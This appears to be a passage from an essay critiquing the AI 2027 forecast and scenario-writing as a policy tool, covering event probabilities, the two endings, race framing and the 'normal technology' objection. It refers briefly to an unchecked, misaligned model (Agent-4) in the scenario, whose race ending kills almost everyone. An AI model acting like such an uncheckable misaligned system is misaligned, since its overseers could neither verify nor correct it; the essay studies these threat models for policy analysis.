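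He also describes the opposite mistake. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some extremely strange event. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include one. But AI 2027 covers about 66 months, from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, and the chance of at least one such event in that time is

$$1 - 0.97^{66} \approx 87\%.$$

The completely normal story would therefore have only a 13% chance of happening. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, though that would have made the scenario easier for critics to mock.

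The exact events of any future are improbable, so the improbability of the exact events in AI 2027 isn't a strong objection to it. It is more useful to ask which details its conclusion depends on. A vote of 7 to 3 would change nothing important, but if officials had no votes, the decision would fall to OpenBrain's leaders, who had already refused to suspend Agent-4.

### Why be so specific?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give two main reasons for writing a scenario in *AI 2027*. Writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed, much as the American military learns from gaming a war over Taiwan. Specific predictions also let people check later who was right.

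*My AI Predictions for 2027* is one critic's attempt to put disagreements with AI 2027 on record before the results are in. The critic expects that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving". People may disagree about what counts as scary or meaningful, which is a good reason to prefer numerical predictions.

Specific stories can also test policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project suggests trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. Someone who wants a treaty, for example, would have to write down who inspects the datacenters and what happens when an inspector finds hidden chips, details that an abstract argument can leave out. The AI Futures Project thinks many proposals fail this test.

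Scenario writing works better for finding problems with a plan than for showing that it will succeed. A skilled writer can make an unlikely success seem plausible, and a writer may miss a solution that a real government would find. The method also depends on other people writing alternative scenarios. Lifland told Filan he was disappointed by how few good ones AI 2027 had inspired, given how much attention it got.

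### What do two endings leave out?

Two endings can make readers think there are only two choices, or that each is about equally likely. Lifland told Filan that the team included a second ending partly because it worried that a single one would seem too confident.

The team also tried to write a slowdown that would end well even if alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a version with realistic geopolitics. This is some evidence that a long slowdown would be difficult to arrange, but the difficulty may come partly from the story splitting in October 2027, when OpenBrain already relies on Agent-4 and China's offer of a treaty has failed. An ending that began in April, when OpenBrain could have refused to build on a model it couldn't check, might have been easier to write.

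AI 2040 depicts the long slowdown that AI 2027 lacks, but it assumes a government willing to choose one. Filan suggested that the slowdown ending of AI 2027 forecasts what governments will do but relies on wishful thinking about alignment, while the new scenario would do the reverse, and Lifland agreed. The team has therefore not written a successful story in which both the politics and the alignment research are fairly realistic.

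Writers can also start from a list of possibilities instead of a single plot. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios in several structured steps, with comments from an independent group of experts. Among other methods, Özcan and colleagues used morphological analysis, listing the possible values of each important factor and looking at how they combine. This makes writers less likely to overlook a slow or uneventful future. But even six factors with three values each give 729 combinations, so their ten endings leave out nearly all the possibilities.

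### Can a story about a race help to start one?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, citing Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warn that powerful people are tempted to see AI as a race and neglect the dangers they share. Stories about a race may strengthen this temptation. For example, a security official who reads AI 2027 could remember that China steals a model and is two months behind, and conclude that America should hurry.

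Almost everyone dies in the race ending, which gives readers who think misalignment is likely a good reason not to race. It will do little to deter an official who expects alignment to be easy, because without misalignment the same story is about the value of winning.

The problem is hard to avoid when advising governments about competition. To explain to decision-makers why the stakes are high, Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves repeat Vladimir Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world. Intelligence Rising also starts its teams in something like a race, so it can show how people behave in a race but not whether a race is inevitable.

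Nobody seems to have measured how much such stories change what leaders do. The facilitators had the impression that players changed their minds considerably about what AI might do, but they based this only on talking to the players and planned a separate study. If war games do change minds, that is a reason to be careful with them, because a player may be convinced by a vivid game whose outcome depended on dice.

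### Is there a decisive moment at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new technology. Regulators, companies and customers would then shape the outcome through thousands of smaller decisions, rather than one committee vote in a single autumn, and would correct many of their mistakes.

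Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that slow adoption in hospitals and factories wouldn't prevent the intelligence explosion in AI 2027, because it happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which only needs to adopt its own models. This answers the point about slow adoption fairly well, but it doesn't address the possibility that research itself will stay slow because experiments take time and need chips. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI labor can speed up research, which a scenario can't settle by assuming a progress multiplier of 50.

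Showing the decision as a "single moment" is partly a storytelling choice, even for people who expect superintelligence. OpenBrain has several chances to slow down before October, and real companies in 2026 made a series of limited pauses rather than one big decision. Lifland also considers much slower takeoffs plausible. His median estimate for getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence is about two years, but he told Filan that he sees roughly a 20% chance that it takes more than ten.

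He pays less attention to the slow cases because they are sometimes harder to analyze and because people could act on them later. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it means the best-known scenarios mostly depict futures in which leaders have a few weeks to decide. They leave out futures in which a government could try a slowdown, see what went wrong and try again a year later.
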